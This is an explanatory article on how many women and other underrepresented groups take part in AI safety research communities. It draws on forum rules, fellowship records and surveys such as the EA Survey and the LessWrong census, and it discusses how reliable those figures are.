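# Participation of women and other underrepresented groups in AI safety research communities

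## The forums, programmes and networks where AI safety research happens

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and AI governance, which deals with the laws, standards and institutions around those systems. Much of the field developed outside universities, on a few discussion websites, in mentoring programmes and in small charitable institutes, and most of its members are men. New people still join through these sites and programmes, so how they are run affects who takes part.

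Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, which affects who is included in a headcount. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for all efforts to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, including organisational processes and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem of highly capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simpler account, in which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this account fits badly with how people in the field think and talk about it. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a separate "AI ethics" community that prioritises well-documented, present-day harms. Under the simpler account, someone who tests recruitment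 software for sex bias does AI safety research, but she may never have visited the field's websites, in which case a survey circulated there would miss her.

### Three forums and their voting rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his long series of blog posts on reasoning. The people and groups around the site, who study and practise clear reasoning, make up the rationalist community. According to the moderators' *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), Yudkowsky hoped from the start that better reasoning would help people think about AI.

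Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before either goes live. They display rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard and recommend that they read a good deal first (the original Sequences run to about 700 posts, though a selection of 50 exists). In 2026 the moderators tightened their rules on text from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Under *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* (2026), first-time users may use almost no LLM text, and software rejects any post that scores too high on an automatic detector. People who are not fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word, with no polishing.

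The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a stricter companion site. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), put membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's writing to the forum. To join, a person must do work that excites several existing members; working on alignment professionally is not enough. An administrator, answering a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, explained that the team accepts hardly any applications and prefers to send invitations in rounds, taking past applications into account. Everyone else can submit a piece for review, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. Everything new on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* page, so a beginner and a senior researcher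 can comment in the same thread with very different standing.

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its posts cover AI, global health and animal welfare. A moderator checks each new user's first post, and after that posts go to the front page by default.

Votes largely determine what gets seen. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, the net total is the item's "karma", and new posts with high karma appear nearest the top of the front page. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, which run on the same software, users also earn karma from what they write, and their votes count for more as their total grows. Under LessWrong's *Vote strength* rules, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 points from a user with 1,000. The gap is larger for "strong" votes. A participant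 in the EA Forum thread *Vote power should scale with karma* said these ranged from 2 points for a new user to 8 for a high-karma user, so one strong downvote from a high-karma user would cancel strong upvotes from four new users.

Users of the EA Forum disagree about whether weighted voting is wise. The participant who gave those figures thought the gap was too large, because they had seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments in animal welfare threads. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that most posts with negative scores deserved them. In a second thread, *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user objected that the system encourages groupthink, and another defended LessWrong as a walled garden whose walls are low enough to climb. These users were not discussing gender, but if the people who built up karma in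 the early years were mostly men, weighted votes would carry some of that imbalance forward. Testing this would require data on who casts the heavy votes.

A post on these sites can count as research output, which surprises people from other sciences. The Alignment Forum's founders meant it to be a "publication destination", and they argued in the forum's FAQ that immediate publication plus distributed voting, a form of peer review, would serve a young field better than journals. Speed is a large part of the appeal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complained to the news site Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. In the same article, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger lists the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for skipping academic venues: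 the people they want to reach already work with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy. The drawback is that some established academics don't take LessWrong entirely seriously. Within the field, though, a series of well-received posts can serve the same purpose as a publication list elsewhere, and people who read everything but post nothing lack such a record.

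### Money, acquaintance and the usual way in

Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and risks of human extinction have merged into a single community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

Transformer reports that donors with ties to effective altruism dominate the AI safety ecosystem, and that the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to AI-related groups and researchers since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which gives the article's critical tone a little more weight. The field clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Alex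 Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told the site that taking on someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to check a stranger from the internet first. This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives an advantage to people already in the network.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people), finds the online forums, and picks a career accordingly. Newcomers usually read for a while, begin to comment and post, take an introductory course, apply for a mentored fellowship, and then move on to a grant or a job. The best known fellowship is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according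 to Transformer. In a survey of 61 people who had taken one introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, the great majority meant to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two meant to seek funding, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

People don't have to follow these steps in order, and many skip some, but each step is easier for someone who knows what the next one is. A reader of the Alignment Forum's FAQ recalled in its comments that in late 2021 they took its reading list literally, started with the first item and found it a confusing introduction, not knowing that better ones existed. An organiser at AI Safety Support, a group that helped people into the field, recalled that many respondents to its 2021 survey wanted help that already existed. She estimated from memory that they made up between 20% and 70% of respondents.

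### Where the jobs are now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed public count of AI safety jobs. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in Stephen McAleese's 2022 estimate. The rows of his technical table add up to about 90 people at four AI developers (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) and about 130 in university groups. The largest single technical employer is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. The remaining 350 or so work mostly at non-profits, start-ups and training programmes. The largest non-technical employer is the European AI Office, with 50, and the AI Security Institute has another 25.

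These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work before making what he calls an intuitive guess, and some of the growth since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations. He counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and commenters thought his figures for companies were too low; one put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. His table therefore probably understates how far the work has moved to AI companies. Transformer describes these companies as doing more and more of it, alongside non-profits with more resources than universities. People can now take safety jobs at companies or ministries without ever having posted on LessWrong, so a description of the field based on forum users will miss them.

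### Kinds of taking part

"Participation" covers at least seven things: reading, commenting, posting, reviewing, applying, being hired and leading. Anyone can read without permission, and reading leaves no public trace. Comments and posts appear under usernames, which may be pseudonyms, so outsiders often cannot tell the writer's sex. Reviewing includes less visible work, such as Alignment Forum members promoting posts, mentors sifting applications and users casting heavily weighted votes. Programmes hold records of who applied, and employers hold records of whom they hired. Leading means directing a team or an organisation, or deciding which projects get money.

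Each forum, programme and network has its own gatekeepers, and a group can be present in one and almost absent from another. Suppose women make up 30% of a site's readers and 10% of its authors. Either something stops many of them from posting, or they never wanted to post. If they make up 10% of both, the cause lies earlier, in who finds the site or cares to stay. Helping readers start to post would do little in that case.

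### Underrepresented compared with whom?

A group is underrepresented when its share of a community is smaller than its share of a stated comparison population. In a hypothetical fellowship where 25% of the fellows are women, that share is low compared with all adults, about half of whom are women, but ordinary or slightly high compared with a pool of AI engineers in which 22% are women. The comparison with all adults reflects everything that happens to people from school onwards, while the comparison with engineers helps show whether AI safety loses women whom neighbouring fields keep.

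Engineering is also the wrong benchmark for the nearly half of the field that works in governance. If 600 technical staff came from a pool that is 20% women, and 500 governance staff from a pool that is 50% women, proportional recruitment would give (120 + 250) / 1,100, or about 34% women overall. An actual share of 25% would be above the 20% in the technical pool but well below the 34% expected for the whole field.

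### Two ways a survey can mislead

Most figures on who takes part come from surveys with self-selected samples, meaning that people chose whether to answer, and those who did may differ from those who did not. For example, an organiser of the 2021 AI Safety Support survey estimated from the timing of the answers that about half the respondents came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles, so the results describe his viewers about as much as they describe the field. Differences in response rates can also badly distort a group's reported share. If a community has 250 women and 750 men, and 10% of the women but 20% of the men reply, the survey will include 25 women and 150 men and will report 14% women instead of 25%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would not correct this error if the response rates stayed the same.

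Small numbers cause a separate problem even when the sample is fair. A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and small samples give wide ranges. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for independent verification of their main claim and found it in none. The observed rate is 0%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 27.8%, so the practice could still exist in a quarter of all papers. He used the Wilson interval, which for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ people is

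$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\%}.$$

If a quarter of a survey's respondents are women, the formula gives an interval of 11% to 47% for 20 respondents, 18% to 34% for 100, and 22% to 28% for 1,000. With 20 respondents, the data cannot distinguish a community that is about one-tenth women from one that is nearly half. The interval also does not account for self-selection, so a survey of 1,000 volunteers can have a narrow interval around the wrong number.

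## How many women take part

Nobody keeps a membership list for AI safety research, so every count of its women comes from a voluntary survey or one programme's records. Three surveys cover the communities where many of the field's people start out. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two questionnaires from spring 2024, one for alignment researchers and one for members of the effective altruism movement who do no technical alignment work. AE Studio is a for-profit company that also works on alignment. The EA Survey covers effective altruism as a whole and comes out every year or two. LessWrong has an unofficial census, run by an organiser of rationalist meetups who does not work for the site.

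| Date | Who answered | How they came to answer | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers (AE Studio) | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum | About 10% |
| Spring 2024 | About 250 EA members outside technical alignment (AE Studio) | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum | About 33% |
| 2024 | 1,916 people who gave a gender in the EA Survey | Volunteers from across the movement | 26.3% |
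| December 2024 | 273 people who gave a gender in the LessWrong census | Volunteers, after little promotion | 11.7% |
| 2023 | 542 people who gave a gender in the LessWrong census | Three-quarters through LessWrong, most others through Discord | 15.5% |
| About 2017 | EA Survey respondents who used LessWrong | Volunteers from across the movement | 15% |

The AE Studio percentages come from rounded ratios of men to women. The oldest row leaves out anyone who chose neither "male" nor "female", which slightly raises the share of women.

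### A dozen women in the alignment sample

AE Studio found almost nine men for every woman in its sample of 125 alignment researchers, which means 12 or 13 women. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from about 6% to 17%, or from sixteen men per woman down to five. It doesn't account for any bias in who chose to answer.

The company recruited nearly everyone through forum posts and donated $40 to a good cause for each eligible respondent. To be eligible, an alignment researcher had to hold grant funding at the time, but only about 80% of the sample had some funding. The published list of donations covers 93 alignment researchers, so there were probably closer to 100 funded researchers than 125. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The employers they listed include OpenAI and Anthropic as well as small training programmes.

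A reader who had quit the questionnaire partway through argued in the comments that the respondents must be junior and less involved, because busy people would not finish a long form from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 75% of them had done alignment work for more than a year and that the form took around 15 minutes. This is a decent answer to the claim that the respondents were beginners, but it doesn't show whether women and men responded at the same rate or whether the forums were the right place to find respondents.

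In another reply, AE Studio wrote that it had reached its two samples through completely distinct channels. If the alignment questionnaire circulated mainly on LessWrong, it drew on a readership that is only about 12% to 15% women by the site's own census, and alignment researchers who never read the site had little chance to answer. A result of 10% would then be close to what we'd expect from that readership, whatever the true share of women in the field.

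A commenter writing on behalf of MATS, whose applicants had recently become less heavily male, asked whether the more experienced respondents were more often men. AE Studio saw no major differences. The ratio of men to women looked more like 5 to 1 when it split the sample at six months' experience and 8 to 1 at one year, and it stayed near 9 to 1 at longer cut-offs. These ratios presumably describe the newer researchers in each split, which would suggest that the field is slowly becoming less male. But only about 31 people in the sample had less than a year's experience. Three women among 31 people is a ratio of about 9 to 1 and four is about 7 to 1, so one more reply from a woman would have been enough to create the trend.

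MATS's records show a larger difference by seniority. Its winter 2023–24 programme had about 4 men per woman among the fellows and 12 per woman among the mentors. Mentors are the closest these sources come to a count of leaders, but one programme has so few mentors that the ratio may again depend on a handful of women. The records also don't show why a larger share of the mentors were men. The mentors may have entered the field when it had fewer women, women may have left before they were senior enough to mentor, or MATS may have invited mostly men.

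### The EA Survey and its missing respondents

The EA Survey is much larger, with 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of the 1,916 who gave a gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary, and 0.9% preferred to describe themselves. The share of men was 75.9% in 2014, fell to 67.9% by 2018, and has since stayed between 66% and 71%.

AE Studio's EA sample had a higher share of women, about a third. Part of the gap probably comes from how AE Studio defined its sample. It left out technical alignment researchers, who are mostly men, and asked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Chance could account for some of the rest, since the confidence interval for 250 people runs from 28% to 39%.

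Women make up a larger share of the people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined years ago. The survey team pointed out that the movement may now recruit more women than it used to, or that women may leave sooner than men. Suppose each year's newcomers consist of 30 women and 70 men, and half the women and a fifth of the men leave within five years. That leaves 15 women and 56 men, so a survey would find 30% women among the newcomers and 21% among those who joined five years earlier, even though recruitment had not changed.

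The overall share of women fell from 29.8% in 2018 to 26.3% in 2024, which somewhat favors the second explanation. If newcomers were increasingly women, and the women stayed as long as the men, the share should have risen gradually. This evidence is indirect, because women who stay in the movement but stop filling in surveys would produce the same pattern.

The latest figure is harder to interpret because fewer people responded. The number of people who gave a gender dropped by 41% between 2022 and 2024, from 3,245 to 1,916. The number of men fell by 39% and the number of women by 47%, so the share of women fell by three percentage points. That drop in share is about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. But some of the missing people may have left the movement, and others may have ignored the survey.

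When a commenter suggested that left-wing members had quit, the survey team used the logins and email addresses that just over 90% of respondents had supplied to track individuals from one round to the next. People on the left were no more likely to stop responding than most other groups. The same check by gender would show whether women who responded in 2022 dropped out of the survey at a higher rate than men.

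Most EA Survey respondents do not work on AI, so even a perfect survey would not measure the share of women in AI safety research. However, men were more likely than women to name research as their main route to doing good, while women more often named community building, communication, or building up skills in running organisations. The share of women among EA members who do research is therefore probably below 26%.

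### Readers and writers on LessWrong

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement who used the EA Forum or LessWrong, the sites that matter most to alignment research, were more often men than members overall. In an older breakdown of the EA Survey (the totals match the 2017 round), 73% of all respondents were men, compared with 72% of local group members, 79% of EA Forum members and 85% of LessWrong users.

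The site's own census gives similar numbers. Among those who answered the question, 15.5% identified as women in 2023 and 11.7% in December 2024. This is not good evidence of a decline, because the intervals overlap (13% to 19% and 8% to 16%) and the number of respondents halved from 558 to 279 after the organiser put less effort into promotion.

The LessWrong census asks for both sex at birth and gender, and the choice of question changes the result nearly as much as the change of year did. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents gave their birth sex as female, but 11.7% identified as women, because 14 of the 32 women were transgender. In 2023 the figures were 10.7% and 15.5%. Comparisons between LessWrong and other communities need to use the same question for each.

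The census also covers many people outside AI safety. Only about 15% of respondents in each of those years gave AI as their field of work or study, or about 41 people in 2024. Its figures describe the readership that the alignment forums draw from and are weak evidence about the people who do the research.

The 2023 census collected data that could show whether women tend to read LessWrong without writing for it. Of the 549 people who described how they used the site, 124 read it without an account, 109 had an account but had never posted anything, 122 had written comments but no post, and 194 had written at least one post. Comparing these answers by gender would show whether women tend to stop at reading, but the census included only 84 women. If they used the site as everyone else did, each category would hold about 17 to 30 of them, so only a big difference would stand out.

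The figures from December 2024 appear to be the latest with a published gender breakdown. More recent data should exist, because the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until January 2026, and its organiser planned to write up the results later that month.

### The wider AI workforce

Whether AI safety has unusually few women depends on the share of women in AI generally, and published figures for that range from 16% to 31%. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, gave two of these figures at an AI summit in India in February (Business Standard, 2026) and a third in another statement. LinkedIn published several more in August. Business Standard and the newsletter The Persistent covered its study of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries, and Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) covered its data on hiring in the United States.

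| Group | Origin of the figure | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals worldwide | UN Women | 30%, or 22% in another statement |
| AI research roles worldwide | UN Women | 16% |
| AI roles at AI companies | LinkedIn, 27 countries | 27% |
| AI roles at other companies | LinkedIn, 27 countries | 31% |
| Executive posts at AI companies | LinkedIn, 27 countries | 13% |
| New hires into AI roles in 2025 | LinkedIn, United States | 26% |

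These figures conflict less than they seem to. LinkedIn's 27% is for AI roles at AI companies and its 31% is for AI roles elsewhere, so the overall share must lie between them. It would be exactly 30%, UN Women's figure, if three-quarters of the people in AI roles worked outside AI companies. According to The Persistent, LinkedIn counts a firm as an AI company when at least one-tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, so a small machine learning team at a bank would be counted in the 31%.

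The basis for UN Women's 22% is less clear. It may be an older estimate, or it may use a narrower definition of an AI professional. A narrower definition can easily make that much difference. In LinkedIn data for 2023, women made up between a fifth and a third of people with AI engineering skills, depending on the industry. Neither 22% nor 30% is obviously wrong, but women's share of AI safety looks more typical when compared with 22% than with 30%.

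Women are about as underrepresented in AI jobs as in technical jobs generally. They make up 28% of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 47% of the workforce elsewhere, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). New hiring in the United States suggests little change, since women took 26% of the AI jobs filled in 2025 and half of the other jobs.

The closest match in the table for technical alignment research is the 16% for AI research roles, since alignment researchers mostly do research. AE Studio's interval of 6% to 17% just includes that figure, so the evidence does not establish that alignment has a smaller share of women than AI research as a whole, though the best estimate is lower. The interval is well below the 27% to 31% for AI jobs in general, but much of that gap may be common to all AI research rather than specific to alignment. Business Standard's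 account of UN Women's 16% does not define a research role, which makes the comparison with AI research less certain.

### What happens when the boundary moves

The alignment figures so far leave out people who study fairness, bias and ethics in AI, a group with a larger share of women. Many of them would count as safety researchers under the simpler account that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined.

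In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) measured the difference in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for 15 topics and took the 50 authors the search engine ranked most relevant to each. No author appeared under two topics, so the sample had 750 people. Tint identified gender from the pronouns in each author's biography, profile or news coverage, rather than guessing from names, and could not identify it for one person.

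Women made up an average of 35% of authors on the three fairness-related topics: 40% for "bias", 34% for "ethics" and 30% for "fairness". The average for the other twelve topics was 18%. Women's share was lowest in speech recognition, at 8%. It was 10% in semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and 22% in language models, the topic nearest to current alignment work.

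Question answering is the exception, with 40% women, the same as "bias". With 50 authors per topic, a share of 40% has an interval of about 28% to 54%, so this may be partly luck. Without it the average for the other topics drops to 16%. The gap between the two groups survives either way, since the intervals for the pooled samples, 27% to 43% and 15% to 21%, do not come close to meeting. (They treat the authors as a random draw, which a search ranking is not.)

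Tint's sample also consists of people who publish often, which may be why its overall share of women is low. Women make up 21% of all 750 authors. Tint cites a 2020 estimate of about 29% among NLP authors and 24% among members of the field's professional association in 2017. The three numbers come from different methods, but a count of prolific authors may well miss women who write one or two papers and move on. Tint also had no data on non-binary researchers, and warns that the archive may not link the papers of transgender authors who have published under more than one name.

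Some simple arithmetic shows what this could do to a headcount of AI safety. Take McAleese's estimate of 600 technical researchers and AE Studio's 10%, which gives 60 women. Now add fairness researchers, 35% of them women. Nobody in these sources has counted how many there are, but the result depends heavily on the number:

| Fairness researchers added | Women in the combined group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
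| 200 | 16% |
| 600 | 22% |
| 1,200 | 27% |

Adding 600 more than doubles the share of women, although no woman has changed jobs and no alignment team has hired anyone. A survey that widened its invitation from "alignment" to "safety and ethics" between rounds would report that rise as progress, even though the make-up of alignment teams had not changed. But someone interested in everyone who works to prevent harm from AI could fairly reply that counting only alignment researchers was misleading from the start.

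Governance raises the same difficulty even under the usual definition of the field, because AE Studio did not survey the 500 non-technical staff in McAleese's count. If 30% of them are women, women make up 19% of the whole field; if half are, the share is 28%. The higher figure may be closer, because governance was the research interest that leaned most towards women among 719 MATS applicants. But applicants to one fellowship are a poor guide to the staff of the European AI Office. Counting the women among the non-technical half of the field would do more to settle the overall share than another survey of alignment researchers.

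## Race, country, language, discipline and politics

There are fewer figures on other groups than on women. The EA Survey has good data on race, country and politics, but only for effective altruism as a whole. The best surveys of LGBTQ and disabled researchers cover the whole field of AI. Nobody seems to have published a count of people in AI safety jobs by race, nationality, first language or disability.

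### Race

Of the 1,866 people who gave their race in the 2024 EA Survey, 75% were white, 10% were Asian and 5% chose two or more races. The white share was 88.5% in 2017 and 78% in 2022, so it has fallen by about two percentage points a year. Part of the latest drop reflects a larger fall in responses from white people than from others. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of white respondents fell by 43%, while the number of non-white respondents fell by 33%, or 227 people.

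Non-white people, like women, make up a larger share of recent joiners than of earlier ones. For non-white people, better recruitment seems a likelier explanation than faster departures, because their overall share of respondents has also risen.

The closest thing to a racial count for AI safety comes from the MATS fellowship, whose *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks applicants' race over four cohorts. Most of the racial groups are small and one cohort is missing many answers, so MATS draws no strong conclusions from the results.

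Race is also hard to define in an international community. The EA Survey takes its default answers mainly from American usage, and its team warns that they may not translate well. In the United States, "Asian" describes a minority and groups together someone from Mumbai, someone from Seoul and a Californian with grandparents from Manila. In Mumbai, caste, religion or first language may matter much more. A Romanian in London counts as white, but she may need a visa and may work in her second language.

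Free-text answers about ethnicity still have to be sorted into categories. Queer in AI, a volunteer network of LGBTQ people in the field, let its members describe their ethnicity in their own words. Many wrote only "Asian", so the organisers used each person's country of origin to choose between East, South and other parts of Asia (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, *Queer In AI*, 2023). They kept both "Middle Eastern" and "West Asian", although the two overlap, because several people had used the first term.

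Researchers also define the racial majority differently. The EA Survey compares white respondents with everyone else. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, a pilot survey of AI workplaces by Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), counts white, East Asian and South Asian respondents together as the majority. Counting Asian respondents as part of the majority in the EA Survey would cut its minority from 25% to about 15%. A fellowship with many Indian and Chinese fellows would therefore look more diverse under the EA Survey's definition.

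### Countries and hubs

About 34% of EA Survey respondents live in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere, including Canada and Australia. About 7%, or roughly 145 people, live in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those live in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

London (6.7%) and the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%) are the largest hubs, but most respondents live outside the major hubs. The most involved members are more concentrated. In London, 49% of respondents put themselves in the top tier of engagement, as did 72% in Oxford, compared with 28% in continental Europe. Living in a hub may make people more involved, or committed people may move to one. A third of the British respondents came from another country, so the British figure depends partly on who could get permission to live in Britain.

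According to *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, 21% of English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one and 5% at a German one. Some articles lack information on where the authors work, so the true shares are probably a little higher. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

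These percentages imply a total of about 56,000 articles, far more than the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count could have written, so the observatory's definition must be much broader than his. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the team wrote its own definition and refined it by having analysts label articles. Many of the authors the observatory counts, particularly in China, have probably never posted on the Alignment Forum.

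Chinese authors were less common in AI safety than in AI research overall, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024). The analysis left out articles with no English title or abstract in both AI safety and the rest of AI, so language would explain the gap only if Chinese researchers write about safety in Chinese more often than they write about other AI topics in Chinese. That is possible, especially for work on domestic regulation, but ETO's data can't confirm or rule it out.

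### Visas, money, English and time zones

The autumn 2026 round of MATS runs from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London. An applicant from Lagos or Jakarta has to get a visa in time and leave home for about ten weeks, perhaps giving up a job. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund, gives restrictive visa rules as one reason for running that fellowship in Cape Town.

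The effect of pay on who takes part is harder to judge. In summer 2023 MATS paid fellows $4,800 a month, and 30% of its alumni later said they would have come without pay. But MATS asked only people who had managed to come. Someone who sends money home to parents, or who would lose a salary by leaving for three months, may never have applied. In the Cape Town appeal, the full cost of a fellow was about $20,500. The stipend was 46% of that, or around $3,100 a month over three months, with accommodation budgeted separately.

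Newcomers also need good English, because nearly everything they have to read is in it. Highly ranked universities in non-English-speaking countries have somewhat fewer respondents in the EA Survey than expected from their rankings. The survey team thinks many early members may have come from English-speaking countries because people there could read the material first. Applications and forum posts also require writing well in English, which is harder than reading it.

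Remote researchers don't need a visa, but they still have to work across time zones. In early autumn, 9 a.m. in Berkeley is 6 p.m. in Cape Town, 9:30 p.m. in Delhi and midnight in Manila. Mentors in London are much easier to reach, because 9 a.m. there is mid-morning in Cape Town and early afternoon in Delhi.

Nobody has published figures that could be used to rank these barriers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports applicants' degree level and whether they are students, but not their country. Counting the offers that fell through because of visa problems would be useful and easy.

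### Programmes outside the hubs

The clearest sign of unmet demand is the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, on how AI systems and people can work together. It took 10 fellows for three months, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT, among others. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that about one applicant in 100 was accepted, which implies around 1,000 applicants. MATS made roughly 120 offers to 2,210 applicants in summer 2026, or about one in 18. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a short application form attracts more casual applicants than a long one. Funding also limited the Cape Town programme, whose organisers had wanted 12 to 15 fellows but had funding for six when they appealed for more money.

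Condor Camp South Africa trained 24 people in November 2024, and its organisers reported the results to their donors on Manifund. Eight participants applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two went further. Six participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

The camp's before-and-after survey is less convincing. At the start, 15 people named a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field. The organisers reported a 28% decrease, which would leave about 8 people if they meant percentage points, or about 11 if they meant a proportion. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just finished a course usually feel better informed. The university groups are stronger evidence because outsiders can check in a year or two whether they still meet.

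Britain and Canada fund a hub led by the University of Cape Town, described in Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* lists planned honours courses, workshops on testing AI systems for weaknesses, and fellowships. In the related field of AI governance, 55 people from government, business, universities and civil society graduated from a pan-African programme, as allAfrica's *55 Fellows Graduate From Pan-African AI Governance Programme* reported. The project's leader said its success would depend on the policy decisions the graduates went on to influence.

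Programmes in Asia and Latin America do not seem to have published comparable cohort figures, though their organisers may simply report to funders in private. The African programmes with published figures rely on foreign funding and often on foreign mentors, so they may move training to Africa faster than they move control over what people research.

### Disciplines

In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, more than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents named cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominate alignment. Few respondents offered a practical way to change this.

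The claim that alignment research has too few neuroscientists is about what the research needs, and the way to test it is to fund some and see whether their work is useful. It makes little sense to call neuroscientists underrepresented in the way that women or Black researchers are. That would mean comparing their share of the field with their share of people who have the right training, but discipline is part of that training, so the comparison can't show whether neuroscientists should be 2% or 20% of alignment researchers.

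Discipline affects which other groups take part. Among MATS applicants, men leaned most strongly towards mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. MATS suggested this was because men make up about 80% of software engineers and physicists, and that women leaned towards governance because they make up about 60% of people in the humanities. Men and women in AE Studio's sample disagreed about whether alignment research needs an engineering background. Requiring an engineering background for a job that doesn't need one will exclude more women than men.

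MATS publishes no breakdown by subject, and its figures on degree level are hard to interpret. MATS concluded that its applicants were slowly becoming less credentialed, but in its table the share with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then dropped to 8% in the fifth. A quarter of applicants in the fifth cohort have no recorded level, so a change in how MATS collected the answers seems a likelier cause of the drop than a sudden fall in applications from PhDs.

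### Politics

Of the roughly 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, only 4 called themselves conservative (95% interval about 1% to 8%), and about 55% called themselves progressive to some degree. The company's sample of 250 EAs leaned further left, with around 80% progressive and 2 conservatives. In the larger EA Survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7% identified as libertarian.

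Political labels have some of the same problems as racial ones. A German Christian Democrat and a Texan Republican may both call themselves conservative but disagree about most things. AE Studio grouped a large number of unusual write-in answers under "Other", so probably more than four respondents hold some conservative views.

By the ordinary definition, conservatives are clearly underrepresented in the field compared with their share of adults in the United States or Britain. A researcher's vote seems unlikely to change an experiment on the inside of a language model, but the imbalance matters in governance. Conservatives hold many of the seats in the legislatures that would have to pass AI laws, and a field with almost no conservative members will find it harder to guess what they would accept. AE Studio raised a similar worry about policy advocacy.

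If the field drove qualified conservatives away, they would count as underrepresented for the same reason as women or racial minorities. The evidence that this happens is slight. When the EA Survey team tracked its 2022 respondents, 85% of the 79 people on the right or centre-right did not reappear in 2024, compared with about 75% of those on the left or in the centre. The interval for the 85% figure runs from 75% to 91%, so chance could explain most of the difference.

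### LGBTQ and disabled researchers

The LessWrong census and the EA Survey give limited evidence about LGBTQ participation, because they cover the communities around AI safety rather than the people who do the research. In 2024, transgender women were about 5% of LessWrong census respondents who gave a gender, well above the usual estimates for the general population, and 4% of EA Survey respondents were non-binary. Neither figure suggests that these groups are missing from those communities.

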